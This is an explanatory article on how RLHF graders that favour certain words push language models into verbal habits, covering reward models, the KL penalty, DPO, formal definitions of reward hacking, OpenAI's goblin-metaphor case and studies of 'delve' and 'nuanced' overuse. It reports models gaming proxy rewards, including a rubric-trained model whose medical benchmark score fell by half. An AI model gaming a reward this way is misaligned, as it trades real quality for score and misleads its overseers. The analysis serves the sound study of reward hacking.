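# Reward hacking through word preferences: how graders that favor certain words change the way language models write

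## How graders train language models, and how a word can stand in for quality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the growing use of goblins and gremlins as metaphors by the models behind ChatGPT to a training signal that gave such metaphors extra reward. This is a small case of reward hacking, because training raised a score without producing the better answers the score was meant to measure.

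The scores come from a grader, which can be a group of human raters, a neural network that imitates their choices, or another language model. If the grader gives slightly higher scores to answers that contain certain words, training can make those words more frequent, whether or not they help readers.

### From raw text to preference data

Language models begin as predictors of text. During pretraining, a developer runs a very large collection of documents through a network and adjusts its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token (a word or part of a word) comes next. Afterward the model can continue almost any passage, but it seldom answers a question usefully. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that continuing a web page and following a user's instructions are different goals. The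 paper described how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a pure text predictor, into the assistant InstructGPT, and its steps became the classic pipeline for training assistants.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. About 40 contractors supplied the examples for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. Examples can also come from another model, whose verbal habits the trained model then copies too.

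To collect preference data, the contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs with a preferred and a rejected answer, so nine answers yield 36 pairs. Developers collect comparisons rather than scores because people find them easier to give. In an early experiment at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent numerical scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful for training (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019).

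A comparison records which answer the rater preferred, but not why. Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer need only be better than the other one, so both can be wrong. Raters also disagree a good deal, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. When two answers are about equally good, a slight difference in tone or word choice can decide which one the rater prefers.

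### The reward model

Training needs far more scores than people can supply, so developers usually train a reward model to score answers in their place. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. A reward model normally starts as a language model. Lambert describes the usual way to adapt it, which is to add a small layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a score.

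To learn from pairs, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, the InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of raters who had supplied their training data only 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6%.

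The same formula can turn a slight preference in the data into a difference in score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train several popular open reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. If a reward model learns exactly that rate and nothing else separates the two answers, the one with jargon will score higher by ln(0.544 / 0.456), or about 0.18.

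The 54.4% figure doesn't prove that raters liked jargon, because answers with technical vocabulary may also have been more accurate, and the raters may have rewarded the accuracy. A reward model's training data has the same ambiguity, since it records only which answer won. If a word is easier to detect than the accuracy that tends to accompany it, the model can end up basing part of its score on the word.

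### Training the model against a grader

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer, called a rollout. The grader scores the rollout, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In the standard setup, an episode consists of one prompt and one answer. The score applies to the whole answer and does not show which words raised or lowered it.

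Instead of using a reward model, developers can prompt an existing language model to compare or score answers. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. Lambert reproduces an influential prompt that instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the length of the answers. The prompt contains no instruction about vocabulary, so it does not correct any preference the judge has for certain words.

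Many judges now work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the particular prompt. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on 402 prompts that test how well a model follows complicated instructions, with an average of 7.44 expert-written criteria per prompt. Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers, and the resulting score was the reward. The mean score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. All the judging for 50 training steps cost about $12, which helps explain the method's appeal. Results from a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, also suggested that the answers had improved, but they were inconclusive.

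### The KL penalty

A reward model is reliable only for text that resembles what it learned from. If the policy wanders far from that text, its scores may mean little. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a charge from the reward, and most later work with reward models has kept it:

adjusted reward = r(answer) − β × log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

The symbol π is the probability the policy gives the answer, and π_ref is the probability under the reference model, usually the SFT model where training started. The average of ln(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With β at 0.05, a policy that gives an answer twice the probability the reference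 model does loses 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035 points, each time it writes that answer.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is valid, preserve some variety in the output, and keep the text coherent. Ouyang and colleagues adopted it specifically to limit over-optimization, in which training continues to raise the score after the answers have stopped improving. However, the penalty penalizes useful and useless changes at the same rate.

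According to Lambert, most training with human feedback still used a KL penalty in 2026, but practice has shifted in other kinds of training. In *Lecture 10* of his course on human feedback, he reports that the recipes for the open models GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 have no such penalty. His own team found that a small penalty made training collapses milder but lowered the reward, so they set its weight, β, to zero. These recipes concentrate on reasoning and tool use, where a program can often check whether the answer is right. There is no comparable check on a judge's opinion of prose. Lambert considers rewards based on program checks much less prone to over-optimization than reward models.

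### Learning from the pairs directly

Preference data can also shape a policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the KL-penalized objective and noticed that its best possible policy has a known form. That policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turning the equation around expresses the reward through the policy:

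r(answer) = β × log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula because both answers in a pair share a prompt. The probability that A beats B can then be written using only the policy and the reference model, so training works like ordinary classification on a fixed set of pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes when the policy currently has the order wrong. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues matched or beat the older reinforcement-learning method on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

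The method skips training a separate reward model, and the policy in effect serves as its own, but it can still learn word habits. If the preferred answers contain a word more often than the rejected ones, the updates can raise that word's probability directly from the data.

### When a score stops tracking quality

All of these methods optimize a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality developers want. The general hazard of doing this is known as Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

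Ziegler and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they trained a model to summarize articles. They told raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and raters preferred its summaries even to reference summaries written by humans. Copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers also suspected that some raters checked for copied text as a quick stand-in for judging accuracy.

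*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, which occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Typically both rewards rise at first, and then the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. Formally, a proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward and lower the true one.

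Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, even though the second robot cleans twice as many rooms. They proved that across all policies, including those that choose at random, such a reversal always exists unless the proxy and the true reward rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Almost any imperfect grader is therefore hackable in principle. The theorem does not show that a given training run will find the reversal, or that the damage will be large.

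*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more strictly, requiring that the optimized policy end up with lower true reward than the policy it started from. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training against rubrics that appears to meet this condition. On a measure from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 54.1 before training to 26.0 after, and an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

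A verbal habit alone would probably not meet the stricter condition, because a model can come out of training overusing the word "goblin" and still be better overall than when it started, with more accurate answers and better instruction following. The habit can still fit the definition by Skalse and colleagues. If readers find the extra words a nuisance, the same model without them would serve readers better but earn a lower score. Their definition is more useful for habits of this size, because the stricter one lets a model's other gains hide the fault.

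### Word preferences and their look-alikes

A grader has a proxy word preference if it tends to score an answer higher for containing certain words when quality is the same. Testing for this requires a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, only in whether they contain those words.

A model's frequent use of a word isn't enough to show that graders favor it, because the word may be common in the pretraining text. In that case, the model would use it often even before any grader scored its answers. Comparing the model with its earlier versions can help separate the two explanations, as can checking where the word appears. OpenAI reasoned that a broad internet trend would have spread creature words fairly evenly across ChatGPT's answers, but they were concentrated in one optional personality setting.

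The word may also be relevant to the task. There is good reason to mention frogs in an answer about pond life, and a grader is right to mark down an answer that leaves them out. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" in its models' training data were legitimate. The word is standing in for quality when a grader rewards it even though the answer would be just as good without it.

Words are useful for studying reward hacking partly because anyone with the text can count them. It takes an expert to judge whether an explanation is clear or a medical answer is sound, and experts disagree. Everyone who counts "goblin" in the same text should get the same rate per million words, and researchers can compare that rate across models, training stages and human writing. A count can help researchers decide what to investigate, but it doesn't identify a cause, because the questions users ask also change.

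A policy can also earn the bonus for a favored word just by writing it, which is easier than getting better at the problem to score higher on correctness. The KL penalty is a weak deterrent at this scale. In the examples above, doubling the probability of an answer lowers the score by 0.035 points, while the jargon bonus raises it by 0.18.

Graders are seldom designed to reward particular words, so it is hard to argue that a rise in one word's use was intended. OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins because of a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style, and creature metaphors were one easy way to produce that style. A rise in length is harder to judge, because a longer answer sometimes does contain more of what the reader needs.

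## The goblin case: one reward signal traced from first sign to removal

Some ChatGPT users had been remarking on goblins, gremlins and trolls in its answers for at least a year before OpenAI published its explanation on April 29, 2026, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. OpenAI says it did not clearly see the habit until November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, but that the habit may have started earlier.

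### First signs after GPT-5.1

Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar in conversation, so OpenAI checked it for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

OpenAI's routine measurements had not revealed the problem. The company notes that a model fault can appear as a collapsing test score or a spike in a training metric, which developers can trace to a specific change. But an answer with one goblin in it can still be correct and helpful, so a test of correctness would not detect the habit. Even after the count, OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming.

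### The Nerdy personality

Mentions jumped again with GPT-5.4, and this time both users and OpenAI staff noticed. A second internal analysis found that creature words were especially common in conversations with people who had selected "Nerdy," one of several optional personalities in ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message, called for a playful, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and enjoy the strangeness of the world.

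OpenAI reported that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin." The other 97.5% of responses had the remaining 33.3% of mentions, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as a response from the rest of ChatGPT.

Training may not explain all of that gap. People who choose a nerdy persona may ask more often about fantasy games, where goblins are common, and a few long answers that repeat the word could raise the count. The system prompt also asks for playful language, so even a model with no special training might use the word somewhat more often. But an unchanged prompt can't explain why the word became more common from one release to the next. That rise led OpenAI to suspect the training that teaches its models to follow personality instructions.

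### The reward audit

To find the cause, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same task that contained neither. Codex, its coding agent, helped with the comparison.

The researchers compared answers to the same task because some tasks earn higher scores than others whatever words the model uses. If they had pooled all the tasks, a batch of easy questions about folklore could have made mentioning goblins appear to raise scores.

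Suppose a task asks why a web page loads slowly, and the model writes eight answers. Three of them blame a gremlin and average 0.70 on the Nerdy reward, while the other five average 0.64. The uplift for gremlins on that task is the difference, 0.06. Averaging the uplift over all the tasks in a dataset shows whether it is positive for the dataset as a whole. OpenAI's account doesn't include its exact formula, so this is only the simplest version of such a comparison.

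The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it gave higher scores to the answers with creature words.

That figure is a share of datasets, not the share of answers that contained goblins or the share of comparisons that a goblin answer won. Some reports confused these measures. Index.vn's *OpenAI addresses goblins language in Codex and GPT models*, for example, said that the reward prioritized creature language in 76.2% of cases. A dataset counts as positive however small the uplift, so the percentage doesn't measure how strongly the reward pushed the model toward the words. In the other 23.8% of datasets, the words made no difference or went with lower scores.

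The result is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI doesn't state how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that can produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them positive. If the words had no effect on the reward, and each dataset were an independent coin toss, 16 or more of 21 would come out positive about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely by chance. This calculation somewhat understates the probability of a fluke, because OpenAI picked out this signal after comparing it with others, and the most extreme of many results is more likely to be due to chance.

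A harder problem is that two answers to the same task can differ in many ways. An answer that blames a gremlin for a slow web page probably has other jokes in it. The Nerdy reward existed to favor playful answers, so it could have scored that answer higher for its general tone, even if the word "gremlin" had no effect on the score. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need counterfactual pairs, such as the original answer and a copy with "gremlin" changed to "fault" or to an equally playful word, but OpenAI describes no such test.

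Whether the grader favors goblins or playfulness in general makes little difference to the policy, because a score for the whole answer reinforces the gremlin either way. The distinction does matter for repairing the grader. A grader that favors goblins needs correcting, but one that favors playfulness may be working as designed, in which case the problem is that the model keeps using one easy way to be playful.

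OpenAI also doesn't identify the grader, which could have been a reward model or an LLM judge. The company doesn't explain why the reward favored goblins and gremlins over other playful images, either.

### Did the habit spread beyond Nerdy?

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of all goblin mentions came from elsewhere in ChatGPT. To test whether the style was transferring, the company tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it, and OpenAI concluded that the wider habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training.

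The finding is consistent with the heavy concentration of goblin mentions under Nerdy, because equal relative growth can produce very different absolute increases. If the Nerdy rate doubles from 80 to 160 mentions per thousand while the rate elsewhere doubles from 1 to 2, the Nerdy answers gain 80 mentions per thousand and the others only 1.

It is harder to reconcile with what happened between releases. OpenAI also published a chart of how mentions of "goblin" changed from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 under each personality:

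| Personality | Change in mentions | Multiple of the GPT-5.2 level |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | decrease | below 1 |

Use under Nerdy grew about fortyfold, while use under the default personality grew by less than two thirds.

The discrepancy may arise because OpenAI took the transfer data during training and the personality data from finished models. If a training run began with a model that already often used the word "goblin" under the Nerdy prompt, the relative rise during that run would be smaller than the rise between releases. Other training might also have reduced the habit in ordinary answers. OpenAI doesn't discuss the discrepancy, so these are only possibilities.

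Quirky and Friendly showed the largest increases after Nerdy, and the two businesslike settings showed none. This pattern is consistent with a habit that spreads most easily to similar styles. But a prompt that asks for a quirky manner may encourage creature metaphors regardless of the Nerdy training. The chart can't separate that effect from transfer, because it includes no model trained the same way without the Nerdy reward.

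OpenAI's chart shows a 64% increase in use under the default personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* reports a 3.2% decrease, against a 3,881.4% increase under Nerdy. If the decrease were right, the habit would not have reached ordinary answers in GPT-5.4, which would be a serious objection to OpenAI's account. But only Efficient and Professional declined on OpenAI's chart, so the 3.2% decrease may belong to one of them. The article also attributes to OpenAI a finding about how often the words occurred in pretraining data, which is not in the company's post. The 64% is the better figure, and it is consistent with some transfer, though a modest amount.

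GPT-5.5 gives stronger evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with that model, but its answers mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4's did.

### The loop into GPT-5.5

OpenAI attributes the persistence of the habit to a feedback loop that runs through supervised fine-tuning (SFT):

1. A reward favors a playful style.
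2. Some of the answers that earn the reward contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin."
3. The word appears in more of the model's rollouts.
4. Developers use some of those rollouts as example answers for SFT.
5. The model trained on the examples produces the word even more readily.

Before the fourth step, goblins become more common only because a grader gives them higher scores. In the fourth step, SFT trains the model to reproduce example answers as written, including incidental words, even if no grader favors those words. If developers store an answer without the Nerdy prompt that produced it, the next model can learn to mention goblins in ordinary replies.

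The loop can also weaken the KL penalty, where developers use one, because the penalty usually measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. Once the SFT model overuses "goblin," the policy can keep doing so without increasing the penalty.

OpenAI found evidence for the loop in GPT-5.5's SFT data, where many examples contained "goblin" or "gremlin." Further investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of tic words. Raccoons and pigeons are not fantasy creatures, which suggests that the model had picked up a type of metaphor based on small nuisances, not just two favorite words. A search for only "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed part of the habit.

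The search shows that GPT-5.5 had the examples available to imitate, but not how much of the increase they caused. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the root of the problem, so its own reinforcement learning may also have included the reward that favored creatures. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much the old examples and any new rewards each contributed.

### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4. Goblin and gremlin mentions then dropped in the traffic of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of the model that reasons before it answers. The drop did not require retraining. Nerdy had supplied 66.7% of goblin mentions, so if its traffic had mentioned goblins at the average rate of the other personalities, total goblin mentions would have fallen by about 66%.

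To fix training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favored creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words. If the loop works as the company describes, removing the reward would not have been enough, because later models would still have learned the habit from examples written by earlier ones. The filter can also throw out sound answers about real animals, such as the many that mention frogs for good reason.

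OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it worked this out. As soon as employees tested the model in Codex, they noticed its tendency to mention goblins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text characters, the result looked more like a goblin.

With the model nearly ready, OpenAI fell back on an instruction in the prompt that Codex gives the model. The instruction forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other animals or creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query." Gizmodo noted that the line appeared twice in the prompt.

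The wider public also learned of the problem through this instruction. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* recounts that Wired covered it on April 28, a day before OpenAI's explanation. People who saw the line began guessing at its purpose. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* includes a post in which Ethan Mollick reasoned that system prompts are usually as short as possible, so the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without the instruction. According to Futurism's *Creature Feature*, Nik Pash of the Codex team confirmed that GPT-5.5's tendency to mention goblins was one of the reasons for the ban.

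An instruction like this affects what the model writes while the instruction is in place, but does not change the network's parameters. OpenAI published a command for users who wanted the goblins back. The command copies GPT-5.5's instructions from the user's computer, deletes every line that contains "goblins," and starts Codex with the remaining lines.

### Outside tests and rival explanations

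Before OpenAI published its explanation, one outside user spent about an hour trying to provoke the habit and published the results as *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. The user tested five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, both without a system prompt and with the one from Codex, and collected ten answers per question. In separate questions, the user asked for a creature beginning with G, a favorite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n," and topics the model would like to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure.

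GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin in its 30 answers to these questions without a system prompt or its 30 with the Codex prompt. GPT-5.2 mentioned goblins most often. Without a system prompt, it chose "goblin" in 13 of 20 answers to the two one-word questions, compared with 3 of 20 for GPT-5.4. The tester took the results as evidence that human feedback hadn't caused the habit, and leaned toward explaining it as a weak tendency that coding personas sometimes bring out. After OpenAI published its account, the tester added a note conceding the point to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had guessed that a few human raters liked goblin imagery and that some quirk of training had given their feedback too much weight.

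The tests are weak evidence against OpenAI's account because they didn't measure the habit the company had found, which was using creatures as metaphors, as when a model calls a software bug a gremlin. A question that allows only a one-word answer leaves no room for a metaphor. The ranking of the models also suggests that the tests measured something else, since GPT-5.2 ranked first even though goblins became far more common in ChatGPT with GPT-5.4. The samples were also small. If a model mentioned goblins in one answer out of 50 on average, a set of 30 answers would contain no mention of them more than half the time.

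Data from ordinary use supported the complaints. Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models, posted a plot of how often successive GPT models had used "goblin," "gremlin," "troll" and similar words. Arena said the plot confirmed the phenomenon and that its site did not instruct GPT-5.5 to avoid mentioning creatures. Futurism collected users' reports, including a bug fix that GPT-5.5 had described with the phrase "goblin with a flashlight" and a chat log with nearly a dozen goblins.

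A reader who commented on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humor. After the model mentioned goblins, the reader told it that goblins were welcome, and they then appeared in every other reply. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests why isolated questions might miss the habit. A request for humor brings the model closer to the style that the Nerdy reward encouraged, and in a long conversation each mention of a goblin becomes part of the text that the model continues.

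Other readers pointed out that programmers used such creatures as metaphors long before language models existed. "Gremlin" is an old name for an unexplained technical fault, and an early Unix manual describes a gnome deep in the system collecting the characters that a user types. This slang could explain why the models could produce these metaphors and why they did so readily in Codex. The reward can explain the sharp increase between two recent models, which old slang can't explain by itself. Both explanations fit if the slang led to occasional goblins early on and the reward then made them more frequent.

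Alexander's main guess, that feedback during training had amplified a stylistic trick, matches OpenAI's account. He also suggested that human raters were responsible, but OpenAI hasn't said who or what produced the Nerdy scores.

OpenAI could test the causal claim directly by training two copies of a model from the same starting point, identical except that only one gets the Nerdy reward. If goblins became more common only in the copy with the reward, including in its answers without the Nerdy prompt, the reward would be the cause of both the original habit and its spread. A third copy, trained with the reward but with creature words filtered out of its SFT examples, would show how much the loop adds. OpenAI reports no such runs. Its repairs can't substitute for them, because the company both removed the reward and filtered the data, and it gives no figures from a model trained after those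 changes.

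## Human raters and the overuse of "delve", "nuanced" and similar words

The goblin case doesn't show how much human raters contribute to such habits. Their influence is easier to study with "delve" and similar words, which chatbots began to overuse in scientific prose. AI companies keep most of their raters' judgments private, so Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University recreated the rating task with paid participants.

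### Twenty-one words without an explanation

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) began with 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Between 2020 and 2024, uses of "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 per million words. The researchers set aside words such as "omicron," which had become more common for obvious reasons, and kept 50 whose rise had no evident explanation. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write nearly 10,000 abstracts from summaries of human-written ones. ChatGPT used 21 of the 50 words, including "delves," "intricate," "underscores" and "showcasing," significantly more often than the human writers had.

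The overuse is unlikely to simply reflect the text that ChatGPT learned from. ChatGPT used "delves" 183 times per million words, compared with 3.2 times in a large set of preprint abstracts and less than once in Wikipedia or a collection of mostly news text. These comparisons can't rule out the explanation, because OpenAI hasn't published its training data.

To test whether the network's architecture was responsible, Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The Base version had only pretraining, while the Chat version also had fine-tuning and human feedback. They measured per-word entropy as a sign of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Base scored 1.616 on human abstracts and 1.633 on ChatGPT's, so ChatGPT's were very slightly less predictable to it. Chat scored 1.051 and 0.886, so ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to it. The two versions share an architecture, which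 suggests that the difference came from the later training. But ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in other ways besides the 21 words, so the test can't tie the result to those words.

The researchers then asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with at least three of the 21 words and abstracts with none. Overall, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant. In half of the test pairs, "delve" or one of its forms appeared in the first sentence, and participants tended to reject those abstracts. In the other pairs, they slightly preferred the abstracts with the overused words, but that difference was not significant either.

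Juzek and Ward suspected that some participants already associated "delve" with ChatGPT. They also blamed their method, which required ChatGPT to use particular words and so produced awkward sentences. One abstract about spinal injuries included the claim that its findings "surpass previous knowledge." A reader could reject that sentence because it is awkward, without having any opinion about the word "surpass."

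### Comparing Llama before and after human feedback

A second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), cut 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half and had two versions of a small Llama model, Llama 3.2-3B Base and Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, each continue them in its own words. Instruct had been trained with learning from human feedback (LHF), the paper's term for any training on human preferences. In Llama 3, the method was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

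The two models produced more than 2 million words each. These are some of the words that Instruct used much more often:

| Word | Uses per million, Base | Uses per million, Instruct | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,342% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3,193% |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,590% |

Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors did in the real second halves of the abstracts. The method also found 28 of 32 words that earlier researchers had linked to AI writing.

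The very large percentages are partly due to how rare the words were in Base's output. Base used "nuanced" only once or twice in about 2.3 million words, a rate of 0.6 per million, so a few more uses by chance would have cut the percentage sharply. "Radar" is on the list because several of the sampled abstracts were about radar, and Instruct stayed on topic while Base did not.

Juzek and Ward turned the increases into an LHF-Score, which estimates how strongly a text's vocabulary resembles the vocabulary that Instruct gained:

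LHF-Score(word) = (1/1000) × 100 × (rate in Instruct − rate in Base) / (rate in Base)

A text's score is the sum of its words' scores, with repeated words counted each time. One "nuanced" adds 8.34, one "reliance" adds 3.19, and one "of," which became only 2% more frequent, adds 0.002. A text with one "nuanced," one "reliance" and ten uses of "of" gets 11.55 from those words. If the writer replaces "nuanced" with a word that both models use equally often, the total falls to 3.21.

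### The rating experiment

The researchers next tested whether people prefer texts with high scores. They reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had Llama Instruct write 500 new versions of each. They discarded versions with fewer than 90 or more than 110 words. They also discarded any that contained one of the 21 words from the first study, because "delve" had attracted so much attention. From the remaining 8,710, they selected 30 pairs with similar lengths and very different scores. The higher-scoring texts averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the lower-scoring ones averaged 1.7 points and 104 words.

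AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants there through the research platform Prolific. About 90% were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Each saw 20 of the 30 pairs, plus five items that checked attention and language skills. After removing unreliable participants, the researchers had 4,039 ratings, or about 135 per pair.

Participants chose the text with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time. If every rating were an independent coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time.

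But the ratings were not independent, because each remaining participant supplied about 19 of them. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allowed for differences between participants and between pairs, and it again estimated the preference at 52.4%. They cited its z-value of 33.2 as confirmation, but that value measures the distance from zero, and the relevant comparison is with 50%. The z-value implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. If raters had no preference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 13% of the time. The experiment provides some evidence that raters prefer these words, but it is weaker than the headline test suggests.

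When the higher-scoring text in a pair contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. The averages imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. These pairs also had some of the largest differences in score, so the preference reversed where the LHF-Score would predict it to be strongest. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to participants as "delve" had. They noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, so it needs a separate test.

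The researchers also excluded 187 of the 400 participants, or 46.8%. Eleven had completed too few items, 158 had failed attention checks hidden in the text, and 18 had answered too quickly. Other online studies have had similar exclusion rates, and careless clicking would have hidden a real preference. Still, companies' raters often work under time pressure, so some of the excluded people may have been more like these raters than the careful readers who remained were.

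Another limitation is that Llama wrote the two texts in each pair separately from the same keywords, so they could differ in sentence structure and detail as well as vocabulary. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and found no clear pattern of other differences, but they couldn't rule one out.

### Which stage of training adds the words?

Even a firm preference among participants would not prove that human feedback caused Llama to overuse certain words, because Instruct was also trained to follow instructions, use tools and avoid unsafe answers. Juzek and Ward argue that human feedback is the most plausible cause, since none of this other training is known to cause overuse.

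Later work on models with more published training stages complicates that argument. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to pick a word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity." To find which stage introduced this preference, Parikh tested OLMo 3.1 32B, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 answers. The rate rose to 14% after SFT, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

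In this case, SFT introduced the word and preference training made it less common. Comparing only the first and last versions could not have distinguished these effects. The result shows that a gap between Base and Instruct can begin before preference training. It doesn't show that "nuanced" has the same history, because picking a word on request is a different task from writing an abstract.

Fiction provides some evidence that preference data contributes to the overuse of certain words. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, such as "lighthouse," "keeper" and the name "Elias." "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories and 2.7 times per million in contemporary novels. In OLMo 3's training data, at least one of the 11 words appeared in 3.0%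 of the SFT stories, 8.0% of the DPO stories and 10.9% of the reinforcement learning stories.

The SFT data still contained the most stories with these words, 2,092 compared with 548 for DPO, because it had far more stories overall. For pairs of answers, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred one, although DPO does little to promote a word that is equally common in the rejected answers. The higher density makes preference data a plausible cause, but counting the words in the rejected stories too would be a better test.

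Juzek and Ward name OLMo as a strong option for extending their work. Counting "nuanced" in abstracts that OLMo writes after each stage of training would show at which stage the word becomes common.

### Why raters might prefer these words

#### Regional English

In April 2024, the journalist Alex Hern suggested that "delve" had reached ChatGPT through African workers. AI companies hire many of their raters in countries such as Nigeria, and Hern argued that the word is more common in formal English there. Willison called this "a pretty solid theory" in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. It remains a conjecture because nobody outside the companies has linked particular raters' choices to the word.

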